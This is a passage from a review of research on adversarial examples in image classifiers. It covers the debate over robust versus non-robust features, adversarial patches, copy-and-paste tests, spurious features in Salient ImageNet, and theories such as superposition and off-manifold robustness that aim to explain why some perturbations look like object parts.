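Goh pointed out that small traces of robust features could leak into the perturbations. Suppose a visible feature has the value +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and PGD can shift it by 0.1. With random labels, about half of the images labelled "cat" show cats and half show dogs. After the attack, their values are 1.1 and −0.9, which average 0.1. For images labelled "dog", the average is −0.1. The feature is now slightly higher on average for the "cat" label, as it is for real cats, so a new network could learn from it. If the feature were the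 shape of an ear, the 63.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10 could come partly from traces of ears too faint to see.

The fixed rule prevents this. If every image labelled "cat" shows a dog, the feature has a value of −0.9 under that label, and a network that relied on it would misclassify clean photographs. The 43.7% is therefore more informative than the 63.3%.

Goh's other comment concerned a detector that mixes a useful signal with a useless one. For example, a unit that detects ears might also respond, by accident, to a fragile pattern that has nothing to do with dogs. PGD could excite the unit by adding only that pattern, and the perturbation would then show no ear. The researchers answered that their results exclude this as a general explanation. The new network would have learned nothing about clean photographs from the fragile pattern, and the visible ears would have had the wrong label, so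 the network should have failed the test. This is convincing for the dataset as a whole, but some individual units could still work as Goh described.

Eric Wallace, another commenter, suggested that the new network was just copying the old one. The researchers largely agreed, but argued that copying helps on clean photographs only if the copied features are useful. They gave the example of a network that associates green backgrounds with frogs. It might label a picture of a horse on grass "frog", and a second network trained on such labels would learn the same association and correctly classify many real frogs.

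### Perturbations that teach a new network nothing

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that a perturbation can also succeed without useful features. Ordinary PGD, he suggested, picks some up along the way. If it changes a dog into a plane, for example, it may make the picture bluer, because planes usually appear against the sky. To avoid this, he trained ten more networks of the same design and looked for a perturbation that minimises

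L(f, x + δ, t) + average over i of L(fᵢ, x + δ, y),

where f is the network under attack, the fᵢ are the ten others, t is the target class and y is the correct class. The first term makes the network under attack answer "plane", while the second keeps the others answering "dog".

The table compares this modified attack with ordinary PGD on CIFAR-10. The last two columns come from repeating the relabelling experiment with the fixed rule.

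| Attack and budget | Target label from the attacked network | Target label from a freshly trained network | Correct labels after relabelled training | Shifted labels after relabelled training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, ℓ∞ of 8/255 | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Modified, ℓ∞ of 8/255 | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| PGD, ℓ2 of 2.5 | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Modified, ℓ2 of 2.5 | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

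The modified perturbations fool the network under attack almost every time but hardly affect any other network. A new network trained on them learns nothing useful from them and relies on the visible object instead. The first row also gives reason for caution about the original experiment, because with ordinary PGD under that budget, the new network gave more shifted labels than correct ones. The faint pattern therefore does not always outweigh the object.

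Nakkiran also built a dataset that, he argued, has no non-robust features. Its images are entirely black or entirely white, apart from slight pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A simple linear classifier could withstand changes of 0.9 per value, on a scale where black is −1 and white is +1. But after a ResNet-18 had learned 99.9% of the 10,000 training labels, including most of the wrong ones, a change of 0.01 flipped its prediction on almost every test image. A network stopped after one pass through the data was robust. The weakness came from memorising wrong labels, not from a hidden feature of the data.

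The original researchers replied that they had never meant to claim that adversarial examples cannot be bugs. A footnote in their paper had already mentioned Nakkiran's construction. They had argued that fixing bugs would not be enough, because useful non-robust features would still leave networks vulnerable. They also saw his results as support for their proposed link between shared features and transfer, which is when a perturbation fools networks other than the one it was made for. They had trained five network designs on relabelled images from a ResNet-50, and the designs that learned most from these images were also fooled most often by the ResNet-50's perturbations. Nakkiran's perturbations fit this pattern, since they do not transfer and networks learn nothing useful from them.

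Both sides therefore accept that features and bugs exist, and disagree mainly about emphasis. The relabelling experiment is the best evidence for features, because it is hard to see how a fault in one network could help another classify clean photographs. Transfer alone is weaker evidence, since networks trained on the same task might share the same faults. Adversarially trained networks are also easier to interpret, but this evidence is ambiguous because adversarial training restricts a network in many ways at once and could produce robustness and interpretability separately.

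Nakkiran had to add a term to the loss to get his bugs, which suggests that ordinary attacks mostly find features. However, Crawford and colleagues found many bugs at small budgets without such a term. Bugs could also be common by default if networks represent more features in a layer than it has units, a condition called superposition. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) examines the role of this condition in attacks on image classifiers.

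So a perturbation that transfers to other networks is likely to contain some pattern from real photographs, but the pattern may not be an object part that people have a name for.

### A sticker that makes a banana a toaster

Training on relabelled images tests thousands of perturbations together, so it cannot show which pattern the classifier uses. A visible patch that changes the label in many photographs makes the pattern easier to identify, because whatever changes the label must be inside the patch.

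Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, replaced part of an image completely instead of adding a faint pattern to all of it. They looked for the patch p that maximises

E[log P(t | A(p, x, l, s))],

where t is the target class and A pastes the patch into photograph x at location l after a random rotation and resizing s. The average runs over many photographs, locations and transformations, so the patch can't depend on any particular background. In their best-known demonstration, the standard network VGG16 labelled a table with a banana on it "banana" with 97% confidence. After they put a printed sticker on the table, it answered "toaster" with 99% confidence.

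As a control, "Adversarial Patch" also tested a picture of a real toaster, pasted in at the same range of sizes, and it was much less effective than the optimised patches. Patches made to look like a tie-dye peace sign kept much of their effectiveness. So the network often fails to output "toaster" when people would recognise one in the picture, and often outputs it when they would see only a tie-dye sticker. Similarly, a patch that looked like a dog's ear might work for reasons unrelated to the ear.

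Brown and colleagues believe that the patches work because a photograph may contain several objects but has only one correct label, so a network has to learn which object stands out most. An optimised patch can stand out more than any real object. They did not test this explanation, but it would explain why the toaster picture is weak, since it has to stand out against everything else in the scene.

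### Pasting real objects to test an interpretation

The sticker may change the label through something people can describe, or through detail that only the network responds to. In *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools*, Casper, Nadeau and colleagues (2021) call such detail "hidden motifs" and use a test that removes it. If people think a perturbation works because it contains coloured balls, and they are right, a photograph of a different object with coloured balls should also work.

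They began by changing the internal activations of the generator BigGAN, instead of individual pixels, until its output made a standard ResNet-50 give a chosen label. Most patches covered one sixteenth of the picture. Like Brown and colleagues, they optimised the patches over many photographs, locations and transformations.

One set of patches made the network classify bees as flies, and the researchers noticed that these patches contained coloured circles. They pasted a photograph of a traffic light into a picture of a bee, and the network's output changed from "bee" with 55% confidence to "fly" with 97% confidence. The traffic light had not been through the generator or the optimisation, so it could not contain a motif tuned to this network. Other patches suggested that adding a blue object would change the network's classification of an Indian elephant to "African elephant", and this worked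 too.

Neither the traffic-light pattern for "fly" nor the blue pattern for "African elephant" is part of the target animal. Casper and colleagues used feature visualisation to find an image that strongly excited the "fly" output, and saw little sign of anything like a traffic light in it. The images for the two elephant outputs did not differ in blueness. The pattern that makes the network label a bee as a fly may therefore be quite different from what the network responds to most strongly in a fly.

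The 2021 results show that such interpretations can be right, but not how often they are. For most pairs of classes, the researchers tried up to ten natural images as patches. They then published the six photographs, out of 50, on which confidence in the target rose most. As a baseline, they shrank ordinary photographs of randomly chosen target classes and pasted them into other pictures. Average confidence in the target was only 0.24%, or 0.18% when they used pieces cut from the centre of such photographs. A randomly chosen piece of a photographed dog would therefore be unlikely to make this network classify a picture as a dog.

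The researchers also tried to make patches that did not look like the target. One patch, meant to produce the label "pufferfish", clearly showed a crane, and the network classified the patch alone as a crane. But the crane's colours and patterning resembled a pufferfish's, and these may have had more effect than its shape when the patch filled only a small part of the picture. A shape that is obvious in an enlarged figure may therefore affect the classification less than the patch's colours do.

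### How often natural objects work

A follow-up by Casper, Hariharan and Hadfield-Menell (2022), *Diagnostics for Deep Neural Networks with Automated Copy/Paste Attacks*, replaced the human interpretation with an automatic search:

1. For a pair of classes, generate ten synthetic patches with BigGAN.
2. Record how these patches activate the network's last layer before the class scores.
3. Search 265,457 natural images for the 300 that activate this layer most similarly, leaving out any that the network itself might label as the target.
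4. Paste each of the 300 into 50 photographs of the source class, and keep the ten that raise confidence in the target most.

The search found working patches for all nine ImageNet copy-and-paste attacks known from earlier studies. The researchers then applied it to 5,000 pairs of classes that the network tended to confuse. Many of the patches could be described simply. Patches of cats made the network classify envelopes as cartons, patches of black and white birds led it to answer "killer whale", and patches of red or orange cars led it to answer "fiddler crab". The birds roughly match the killer whale's colouring, which is a visible property of the target but not a part such as a fin.

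The table gives the share of natural patches that changed the label to the target in at least half of the source photographs. A photograph that the network already labelled as the target does not count as changed.

| Source and target classes | Natural patches | Share that worked at least half the time |
|---|---|---|
| Often confused, all selected patches | 50,000 | 6.9% |
| Often confused, best patch for each pair | 5,000 | about 19% |
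| Often confused, patches cut from photographs of the target | control | 10.4% |
| Clothing to traffic objects | 1,000 | 0.1% |

Comparison with the third row shows that, with the same amount of screening, pieces of the target itself worked more often than other natural objects, as one would expect if the network uses some real features of the class. The pieces still usually failed, though. The success rates may be somewhat too high, because the researchers chose the ten best patches using 50 photographs and seem to have measured success on the same photographs.

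Clothing and traffic objects gave the clearest sign of hidden motifs. The synthetic patches usually worked on more than half of the photographs, but only one of the 1,000 natural patches did, even though the natural objects activated the last layer in a similar way. The search may have missed better objects, and 54% of the natural patches did fool the network at least once. Still, the features people can describe probably explain only a small part of why a synthetic patch works between unrelated classes. *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (2023) reports the same difficulty with dissimilar classes.

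This complicates the study of ears, because a new ear would be easiest to recognise when the classes are unrelated, such as fish and dogs.

### Sorting amplified patterns into object and background

In *Salient ImageNet*, Singla and Feizi (2021) started from the patterns themselves, rather than from a change of label as copy-and-paste tests do, and asked people whether each pattern belonged to the object. They used a ResNet-50 adversarially trained with an ℓ2 budget of 3 and examined the 2,048 units in its last layer before the class scores. For each of 232 ImageNet classes, they picked the five units that contributed most to the score on average, where a unit's contribution is its activation multiplied by its weight for that class.

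For each unit, workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, saw the five photographs that activated it most, heat maps showing where in each photograph it responded, and versions of the photographs that the researchers had perturbed to increase its activation and so amplify one feature. In one example, the heat map covered both a cougar and some wires in front of it, so it was unclear what the unit responded to. The perturbation strengthened the wires but not the cougar. Someone who had seen only the label "cougar" and the heat map could easily have concluded that the unit detected part of the animal.

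Five workers judged whether each pattern belonged to the main object, a separate object or the background. Singla and Feizi called a feature "core" if most workers chose the main object and "spurious" otherwise. Of the 1,160 features, 1,000 were core and 160 spurious, and 93 of the 232 classes had at least one spurious feature. For "miniskirt", "seatbelt" and "space bar", all five features were spurious. In *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (2022), Singla, Moayeri and Feizi extended the study to all 1,000 classes. They found 4,370 core features and 630 spurious, and 357 classes had at least one spurious feature.

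About 87% of the features thus belonged to the object, but "core" includes fur, colour and overall shape, so this is not the share of features that are parts. The workers also knew the class and saw real photographs of it, so the study does not show that they could have recognised the patterns from the perturbations alone.

The same pattern can also belong to the object in one class and the surroundings in another. One unit, which probably responds to mountains, was core for "valley" and "volcano" but spurious for "ski", "marmot" and "Alpine ibex". If a perturbation towards "marmot" adds a mountain ridge, it may accurately show what the network has learned about photographs of marmots.

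### Adding noise to the water and the bird's head

A standard network may not use a feature that contributes to a robust network's score. To test whether it does, Singla and Feizi added random noise to the regions where a feature appeared and measured how much the accuracy of a standard ResNet-50 fell. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.25, about 64 levels, which left the content of the photographs recognisable. They chose noise over blacking out the regions because the network hadn't been trained on photographs with blacked-out regions and might have failed for that reason alone.

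The network correctly labelled 95.4% of the clean photographs in the class "drake". Noise on any spurious region, such as the water, lowered accuracy by at least 41.5 percentage points, while noise on any core region, such as the bird's head, lowered it by at most 4.6 points. For 34 of the 93 classes with a spurious feature, noise on some spurious region lowered accuracy by at least 20 points more than noise on some core region. Across all the classes tested, four standard networks lost about as much accuracy from noise on spurious regions as from noise on core regions.

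The large drop for water is good evidence that the network relies on it. The small drop for the head is harder to interpret, because the network may still have made out the head through the noise, or it may have used the rest of the body instead, just as speckle can hide the effect of deleting an ear. The noise was also stronger in some regions than in others, although Singla and Feizi found similar trends after matching its average size.

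Adversarial training does not remove this reliance on surroundings. Singla and colleagues tested 42 networks on the larger dataset and found that adversarial training made ResNets more sensitive to spurious features. This is consistent with the robust horse and zebra classifier, which associated horses with blue sky. Training directly against noise outside the object worked better, raising accuracy under such noise by about 12 percentage points without reducing accuracy on clean images.

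### What each kind of test can establish

The tests answer different questions, and a positive result in one does not imply a positive result in another.

| Intervention | What a positive result shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Train a new network on relabelled perturbed images | The perturbations contain patterns that predict the class in clean photographs | What the patterns look like, and which one changed a given label |
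| Paste an optimised patch into many photographs | Something in the patch is enough to change the label | Which part of the patch does so, and whether people can see it |
| Paste a natural object suggested by a perturbation | A pattern that people can describe is enough to change the label in some photographs | How much of the original perturbation's effect came from that pattern |
| Add noise to a region of a photograph | The network's answer depends on the region | Whether shape, colour or texture matters there, and whether perturbations exploit it |

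Pasting would be the most direct of these tests for an ear. A researcher could cut a dog's ear out of a perturbation, paste it into photographs of fish, and do the same with a photographed ear of the same size. If only the ear from the perturbation moved the classifier toward "dog", its effect would probably come from hidden detail. If both ears did, the shape of an ear would be a much better explanation, though the researcher would still need to check for the effect of fur texture, for example by pasting in the same ear cut into shuffled pieces.

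### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Recent studies have made some of these interventions inside the network. *Inference Dynamics* (2026) removes the effect of a visual cue at successive layers and checks whether the decision changes. In the early layers, information about an ear sits roughly where the ear is in the image. Later layers can spread it to other positions, so deleting the original position may not remove its influence. Classifiers "keep using visual cues after they are removed", as the paper's subtitle puts it. If deleting the ear's position in a late layer doesn't change the decision, the network may still have used the ear.

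The paper contrasts its method with two older kinds of intervention. An interchange intervention replaces part of the network's internal state with the corresponding state from another input, to test whether that part plays a suspected role. In concept erasure, researchers remove information about an attribute and check whether it can still be recovered. Even if "has ears" can be recovered from a layer, the classifier's decision may not depend on it.

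*Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) uses something close to an automated copy-and-paste test. The method takes an image that a classifier labels healthy, finds similar images, and looks up the pixel values that an earlier analysis identified as causes of the classifier's answers. It keeps inserting these values into the healthy image until the classifier labels it diseased. The paper argues that the result need not look medically plausible if the aim is to audit the classifier.

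*Counterfactual Visual Explanation via Causally-Guided Adversarial Steering* (2025) gives more weight to appearance. It uses a causal model of how images arise to guide visible changes towards meaningful ones, and a diffusion model to filter out noise. If the label flips, the whole change was enough to flip it, but identifying the part responsible would take further edits.

*Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) extends the findings of Ilyas and colleagues on non-robust features from everyday photographs to biomedical images. *Natural Jammers* (2026) identifies clean test images on which robust networks do better than standard ones, and attributes the standard networks' errors to non-robust features that point to the wrong class. Any two networks will differ on some images by chance, so this claim depends on the paper's causal evidence for a mechanism it calls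 "Spectral–Spatial Locking". If this mechanism is right, patterns that people cannot see sometimes make standard networks misclassify a clearly visible animal in an unaltered photograph.

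## Theories of why some perturbations look like object parts

PGD runs the same steps on every network, yet it turns a photograph into noise on a standard network and into something like another animal on a robust one. Four theories explain this difference by how adversarial training changes a network. They overlap, and more than one may be right, but each leads to a prediction that the others don't.

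### Many weak features and one strong one

The toy model of Tsipras and colleagues has one strong feature and 10,000 weak ones. The strong feature equals the label (+1 or −1) 95% of the time. Each weak feature has a mean of 0.03 in the direction of the label and noise with a standard deviation of 1. The sign of a single weak feature matches the label only 51.2% of the time, but the sign of their average matches it 99.9% of the time.

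If an attacker shifts every number by 0.06 against the label, the average becomes wrong as often as it was right before, but the strong feature only falls from 1 to 0.94. Flipping the strong feature's sign takes a shift of more than 1.

Standard training relies mainly on the weak features and weights them equally, so the best ℓ∞ perturbation consists of 10,000 tiny changes, each 6% as large as the noise already there. (The proof, for a common linear classifier called a support vector machine, needs a slightly larger mean of 0.04.)

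Adversarial training sets the weak features' weights to zero. With weight w, a weak feature adds 0.03w to the average score for the correct label but lets the attacker subtract 0.06w, so the classifier does better without it. The strong feature adds 0.9w and also lets the attacker subtract 0.06w. To mislead the resulting classifier, an attacker has to change the strong feature, a single number, by more than 1. The model therefore predicts small, scattered changes for a standard classifier and a large, concentrated change for a robust one. Because the classifier is linear, a bigger budget would only make the scattered changes stronger.

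The model also explains why making a classifier more robust can lower its accuracy. Suppose a classifier is right 99% of the time on unperturbed data. The strong feature is wrong in 5% of cases, and the classifier can misclassify at most a fifth of those, so it must usually follow the weak features in those cases. When an attacker reverses the weak features in an ordinary case, the result looks exactly like one of the rare cases with the opposite label. The classifier usually follows the weak features again, so its accuracy under attack is at most a fifth of 95%, or 19%.

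Real images have some of this structure. Tsipras and colleagues trained linear classifiers to tell handwritten 5s from 7s. The standard classifier gave weight to pixels that barely correlated with the digit, while the adversarially trained one ignored every pixel whose correlation fell below a threshold set by how large a perturbation the attacker was allowed. *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (Goh, 2019) split CIFAR-10 photographs of trucks and frogs into patterns from coarse to fine. The fine patterns were less useful for telling the classes apart and easier to disturb, and no single pattern was both useful and fragile. Adding up the fragile patterns, each multiplied by the sign of its correlation with the label, produced a feature that was useful and fragile.

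If weak features are the whole problem, ordinary training should be enough once they are removed from the data. Tsipras and colleagues tested this on the digits by training a classifier in the ordinary way on only the most strongly correlated pixels. It withstood attacks even better than the adversarially trained one. This is good support for the theory in a very simple case, but the test measured only accuracy under attack. It doesn't show whether a large perturbation computed for a deep network trained this way would contain a recognisable shape.

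The model's features have no shape or position, so the strong one could represent a patch of blue sky as easily as an ear. The model also depends on the ℓ∞ norm. To bring the average of the weak features to zero, an attacker must change each by 0.03, a total ℓ2 distance of 0.03 × √10,000 = 3. The strong feature reaches zero after a distance of 1, so it would be the easier target for an attacker with an ℓ2 budget. Yet most of the networks that produced recognisable pictures for Santurkar and colleagues were trained against ℓ2 perturbations. To account for those networks, the model would need to give the strong feature larger values, such as ±10. This is an extra assumption, though a plausible one for an object part that covers many pixels.

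### Ignoring changes that leave the set of natural images

A photograph of a dog remains plausible if the light shifts or the dog turns its head, but far more of the possible changes to it just add noise. In *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023) treat natural images as a manifold, a smooth, curved surface with far fewer dimensions than the space around it. A small change along the surface is on-manifold, and a change at right angles to it is off-manifold. They argue that a network's input gradients are perceptually aligned, or meaningful to people, when the network responds much less to off-manifold changes than to on-manifold ones, a property they call off-manifold robustness.

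The mathematics is short. The gradient g is the sum of an on-manifold part and an off-manifold part, and a small change u moves the network's output by about g·u. If u is random noise with variance σ² in every direction, the average squared response is σ²‖g‖², and the off-manifold noise alone contributes σ²‖g_off‖². The off-manifold share of the response is therefore

‖g_off‖² / ‖g‖²,

which is also the share of the gradient's squared length that points off the manifold. So for small noise, being robust off the manifold and having a gradient that lies along it are the same thing. As an example, suppose a CIFAR-10 photograph can vary naturally in 20 of its 3,072 dimensions. A gradient in a random direction would then have 99.3% of its squared length off the manifold and would look like noise.

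Because this theorem is close to a restatement, the theory depends on two further claims: that robust networks ignore off-manifold changes, and that people find on-manifold gradients meaningful. The first claim is surprising, since adversarial training penalises sensitivity equally in every direction. Srinivas and colleagues argue that a network must stay sensitive to some on-manifold changes to tell photographs of cats from photographs of dogs, but classification doesn't require sensitivity to off-manifold changes, so the penalty can remove it. They acknowledge that this explanation is not rigorous.

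Their experiments support the first claim. They trained ResNet18 networks on CIFAR-10 to many levels of robustness and estimated the manifold with an autoencoder, a network that compresses images and rebuilds them. The least robust networks responded more to off-manifold than to on-manifold noise. As robustness increased, the off-manifold response fell steadily while the on-manifold response stayed about the same. With very strong training, the on-manifold response fell too, and accuracy dropped sharply.

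To measure how meaningful the gradients were, Srinivas and colleagues compared them with the output of a diffusion model, which indicates how to change a picture to make it more probable as a natural image. The similarity rose with robustness up to an intermediate level, then declined. Similarly, in the experiments by Gaziv and colleagues, training with an ℓ2 budget above 3 did not make perturbations more effective on people. Salvatore and colleagues' finding that more robust networks assign each class a lower-dimensional set of images also fits the theory.

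This theory and the toy model of Tsipras and colleagues make different predictions about training with random noise. If we add noise of standard deviation 1 to each of the toy model's 10,001 numbers, the average of the weak features is still right 98% of the time, but the strong feature is right only 81% of the time. Training on such data would make a classifier rely even more on the weak features, so its perturbations should stay scattered. Srinivas and colleagues' theory predicts that random noise will work much like adversarial training, because it also penalises sensitivity in every direction. Their results agree with this prediction, since networks made robust by averaging over random noise, or by a direct penalty on the gradient, showed the same rise and fall in similarity as those trained with PGD.

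Fel also reports aligned gradients in 1-Lipschitz networks, whose output can never change by more than the image does. Following these gradients also produced convincing feature visualisations. Adversarial training is therefore only one way to get gradients that look meaningful.

The theory also predicts where a perturbation should fall. Srinivas and colleagues divide a photograph into a signal, which helps to predict the label, and a distractor, which doesn't. If cats and dogs appear against the same range of backgrounds, the background is a distractor, and the gradient of a perfect classifier would be zero there. They tested this by adding a letter A to handwritten digits as a distractor. A standard network responded less to noise on the letter than to noise on the digit, and the difference was much larger for a robust network. Where the background predicts the label, it belongs to the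 signal, so the theory would lead us to expect associations like the one a robust classifier made between blue sky and horses.

The second claim, about what people find meaningful, has weaker support because Srinivas and colleagues did not ask people to rate the gradients. They used LPIPS to measure how similar the gradients were to the diffusion model's output. This similarity indicates how natural a gradient looks overall.

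The theorem also covers only small changes to a natural image, and a large perturbation soon goes beyond those. PGD can lengthen an existing ear without leaving the manifold of natural images, but growing a new ear may require leaving it, because an animal with a half-transparent ear is not a natural image.

### Eyes and mouths in the gradients of face classifiers

In pictures from October 2026, the gradients of adversarially trained face classifiers trace the eyes, nose, mouth and contours of the face. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (Smith, Torp and Breuer, 2026) studies model inversion, a privacy attack that tries to reconstruct the face of someone in a classifier's training data. The attacker adjusts the input of a face generator until the classifier recognises that person. The paper tests the attack on face classifiers trained in 13 ways and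 shows the gradients it followed for two people. More robust networks generally had more recognisable gradients.

Two training methods meant to protect privacy are exceptions. Under the usual attack, a separate classifier recognised the right person in only 10.5% of the reconstructions from a NegLS network, even though the network's gradients traced the eyes, nose and mouth. When Smith and colleagues changed the attack's loss function and step size, the figure rose to 69.2%. With the other method, Trap-MID, the gradients looked much less like a face, yet the same kind of change raised recognition from 40.1% to 87.3%. So a gradient that looks like noise can come from a network that has stored a good deal of information about faces, and a different attack may extract that information.

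Smith and colleagues also scored how well the gradients matched the changes the generator could make, which is a different kind of alignment from the one Srinivas and colleagues measured. On networks left out of the fitting, the score explained little of the variation in how much an attack recovered, with a pseudo-R² of 0.085, where 1 would be a perfect fit. Robustness explained more, with a pseudo-R² between 0.60 and 0.74, depending on the attack and on the classifier that judged the reconstructions.

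The heat maps are limited evidence about parts because they show where the gradient is large, not what following it would add to the image. Every image came from a face generator, so the eyes were there before the classifier had any influence. The result still fits the idea of a signal. Everyone in the training data has eyes, so a classifier that tells people apart has to respond to the shape or colour of the eyes rather than their presence, and much of that information lies along the edges of the eyes.

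### Storing more features than there are dimensions

One possible explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more features in a layer than the layer has units. A layer with 512 units can give at most 512 features directions at right angles to one another. It can store more if their directions overlap slightly, which causes little interference as long as few features are active at once. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, point out that a ResNet-18 for ImageNet has to use overlapping directions, because its last layer before the class scores has 512 units and there are 1,000 classes.

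When such a network reads the strength of feature j, it gets

aⱼ + Σ aᵢ(vᵢ·vⱼ).

Here aᵢ is the strength of feature i, vᵢ is its direction (with length 1), and the sum over all the other features is the interference. It is small for ordinary photographs, because most of the aᵢ are zero. But suppose 1,000 other features, which need not be related to dogs, each overlap with the "dog" feature by 0.05, and an attacker raises each of them by 0.02. Each one adds 0.001 to the reading for "dog", so together they add 1, as much as a fully active dog feature.

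Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, suggest that perturbations of standard networks look like noise because the features these networks store overlap. If adversarial training reduces the overlap, an attacker who wants an image classified as a dog gains less from unrelated features and has to add something that the network stores as part of a dog.

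Gorton and Lewis first experimented with toy networks that compress 100 features into 20 units and then reconstruct them. Such a network stores more features when fewer are active at once, so they could control the amount of superposition. More superposition made the networks easier to disturb, apart from a dip where the networks stored features in opposite pairs. Adversarial training reduced superposition. In the pair of networks they compared in detail, the average interference was about twice as high in the standard network as in the adversarially trained one.

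Nobody can yet directly set the amount of superposition in a real network, so Gorton and Lewis used sparse autoencoders to study it in ResNet18. A sparse autoencoder reconstructs a layer's activity from a small number of features, which should be harder when the layer stores more features. Among ImageNet networks trained with ℓ2 budgets of 0, 1, 3 and 5, the more robust networks had better reconstructions for a given number of active features. Gorton and Lewis could think of no explanation other than reduced superposition, but activity that varies in fewer ways would presumably also be easier to reconstruct.

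PGD also raised the average number of active features in the last stage of ResNet18 from 126 on clean images to 351, while a one-step attack raised it only to 128. We would expect PGD's increase if it combined many small interferences, but this isn't decisive, because a photograph of a cat and a dog would probably also activate more features than a photograph of a cat alone.

Stevinson and colleagues compared attacks with the perturbations predicted from the overlaps. In toy networks with 6 to 90 classes and a third as many dimensions, the cosine similarity between the two was 0.92 to 0.97, compared with 0 for random perturbations. This close match is unsurprising because the networks were linear. The best perturbation of a linear network is its gradient, which PGD follows, and the prediction is a formula for that gradient.

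Their result on transfer is more informative. As different networks' features became more alike in arrangement, the share of perturbations that also fooled another network rose from 5% to 98%. They conclude that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable but isn't necessary.

### The features that adversarial training drops

If adversarial training reduces superposition, it must either rearrange the features or discard some. Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, tested which happens in the toy network of Gorton and Lewis. Of the 100 features, 30 were strong, with values multiplied by 6, and 70 were weak, with values multiplied by 0.2. The adversarially trained network dropped exactly the 70 weak features at all four levels of sparsity tested. At two of these levels, the standard network kept all 100 features, so the weak ones were not dropped for lack of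 space. The dropped features also interfered more with other features than the kept ones did.

This connects superposition to the weak features of Tsipras and colleagues. The network discards weak features, and the remaining features need to overlap less. However, the settings almost guarantee this result. When each feature is active a tenth of the time, the attacker's budget is about 0.9, while a weak feature never exceeds 0.2. The attacker can change a weak feature by more than four times its largest value, and the network loses almost nothing by dropping it. The network also has no classes, since it only reconstructs its input, so "weak" just means small. Elimadi calls the setup an approximation and suggests repeating the test on real networks with sparse autoencoders.

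Adversarial training doesn't always reduce superposition, either. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) estimates how many units a layer would need to store its features without interference. Adversarial training reduced the number of features when the task was demanding relative to the network's size, but could increase it when the task was simple. If perturbations become recognisable because superposition falls, adversarial training should make them less recognisable, or at least no more recognisable, in a large network trained on a simple task. Measuring both superposition and recognisability in the same networks would help test this explanation.

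The theory's most distinctive prediction is that giving a network more dimensions for the same features should alone make its large perturbations look less like noise, even with the same photographs and ordinary training. The other three theories give no reason to expect this. Stevinson and colleagues came close to testing it when they inserted narrow layers of different widths into vision transformers and found that attacks had the structure their theory predicts. But that structure describes how the attacks change the network's internal activity, so finding it doesn't show whether a person would see anything in the perturbations.

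### Small patterns that belong to larger ones

*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* proposes that many of the patterns behind noisy perturbations are small components of recognisable things, whereas the other theories treat these patterns as unrelated to anything people would recognise. The texture of a dog's nose, for example, predicts "dog" very well but is easy to imitate. Someone who sees only the imitation, spread thinly over a photograph of a cat, has no reason to think of a nose. The paper calls such patterns "entangled" with the larger, more robust pattern of the whole dog. It distinguishes them from artefacts, which also predict the class in a particular dataset but have no connection with the object.

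To test this, the researchers needed a network that had learned only non-robust features and images in which only robust features were useful. They trained the network on relabelled images, as Ilyas and colleagues had done. They made the images by changing random photographs until a robust network represented them like the test photographs. If non-robust features were all artefacts, the network trained on relabelled images should do no better than chance on these images.

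On CIFAR-10, where guessing gives 10%, the network scored 21% to 23%. But Goh had pointed out that training on random labels can let a network learn faint traces of robust features. When the labels were shifted by a fixed rule instead, which removes this advantage, it scored only 11% to 14%. On nine broad ImageNet classes, where guessing gives 11%, the corresponding network scored 22% to 24%.

These results contradict the toy model of Tsipras and colleagues in its simplest form. In that model, the weak features are independent of the strong one once the label is known, so a classifier that had learned only weak features could not distinguish inputs that differed only in the strong one. However, the CIFAR-10 effect is small. The test also assumes that the altered images contain no useful non-robust patterns of their own, which is hard to guarantee when the network used to make them was only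 slightly robust. The dog's nose and the cat's whiskers are illustrations, because the experiment measured accuracy and did not identify any pattern as either one.

### Why slightly robust networks transfer best

If the entanglement theory is right, perturbations of one standard network should often fail to transfer to another, because a dog has many small components and each network may learn a different selection of them. A slightly robust network should respond to larger patterns that include many of these components, so its perturbations should transfer to more networks.

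Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way*, tested this with 1,000 ImageNet photographs, each perturbed towards a different wrong class by up to 16 levels out of 255. They computed the perturbations on ResNet50 networks that differed in their ℓ2 training budget and tried them on other networks. The table shows how often four of these other networks, all trained without adversarial images, gave the target label.

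| Network tested | Source trained at 0 (standard) | Source trained at 0.1 | Source trained at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 40.0% | 78.8% | 62.4% |
| ResNet50V2 | 15.3% | 64.5% | 59.5% |
| ViT, a vision transformer | 3.9% | 33.4% | 36.0% |
| CLIP | 0.4% | 11.2% | 26.7% |

The results in the left-hand column are hard to explain with the strong-and-weak-feature model. Tsipras and colleagues noted that in their model, perturbations computed for one standard classifier should also fool others trained on the same kind of data, because these classifiers all rely on the same weak features. But perturbations computed for a standard ResNet50 caused another version of ResNet50 to predict the target class only 15.3% of the time.

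Springer and colleagues also altered one photograph to match another in the source network's last layer before the class scores, then checked whether the two matched in other networks. In VGG16, their average similarity was 0.33 with a standard source network, 0.53 with one adversarially trained at 0.1, and 0.33 with one trained at 5. They suggest that very robust networks don't use the small patterns that standard networks use, so perturbations made with them leave those patterns unchanged. When the target network was itself adversarially trained, however, perturbations from more robust source networks worked better.

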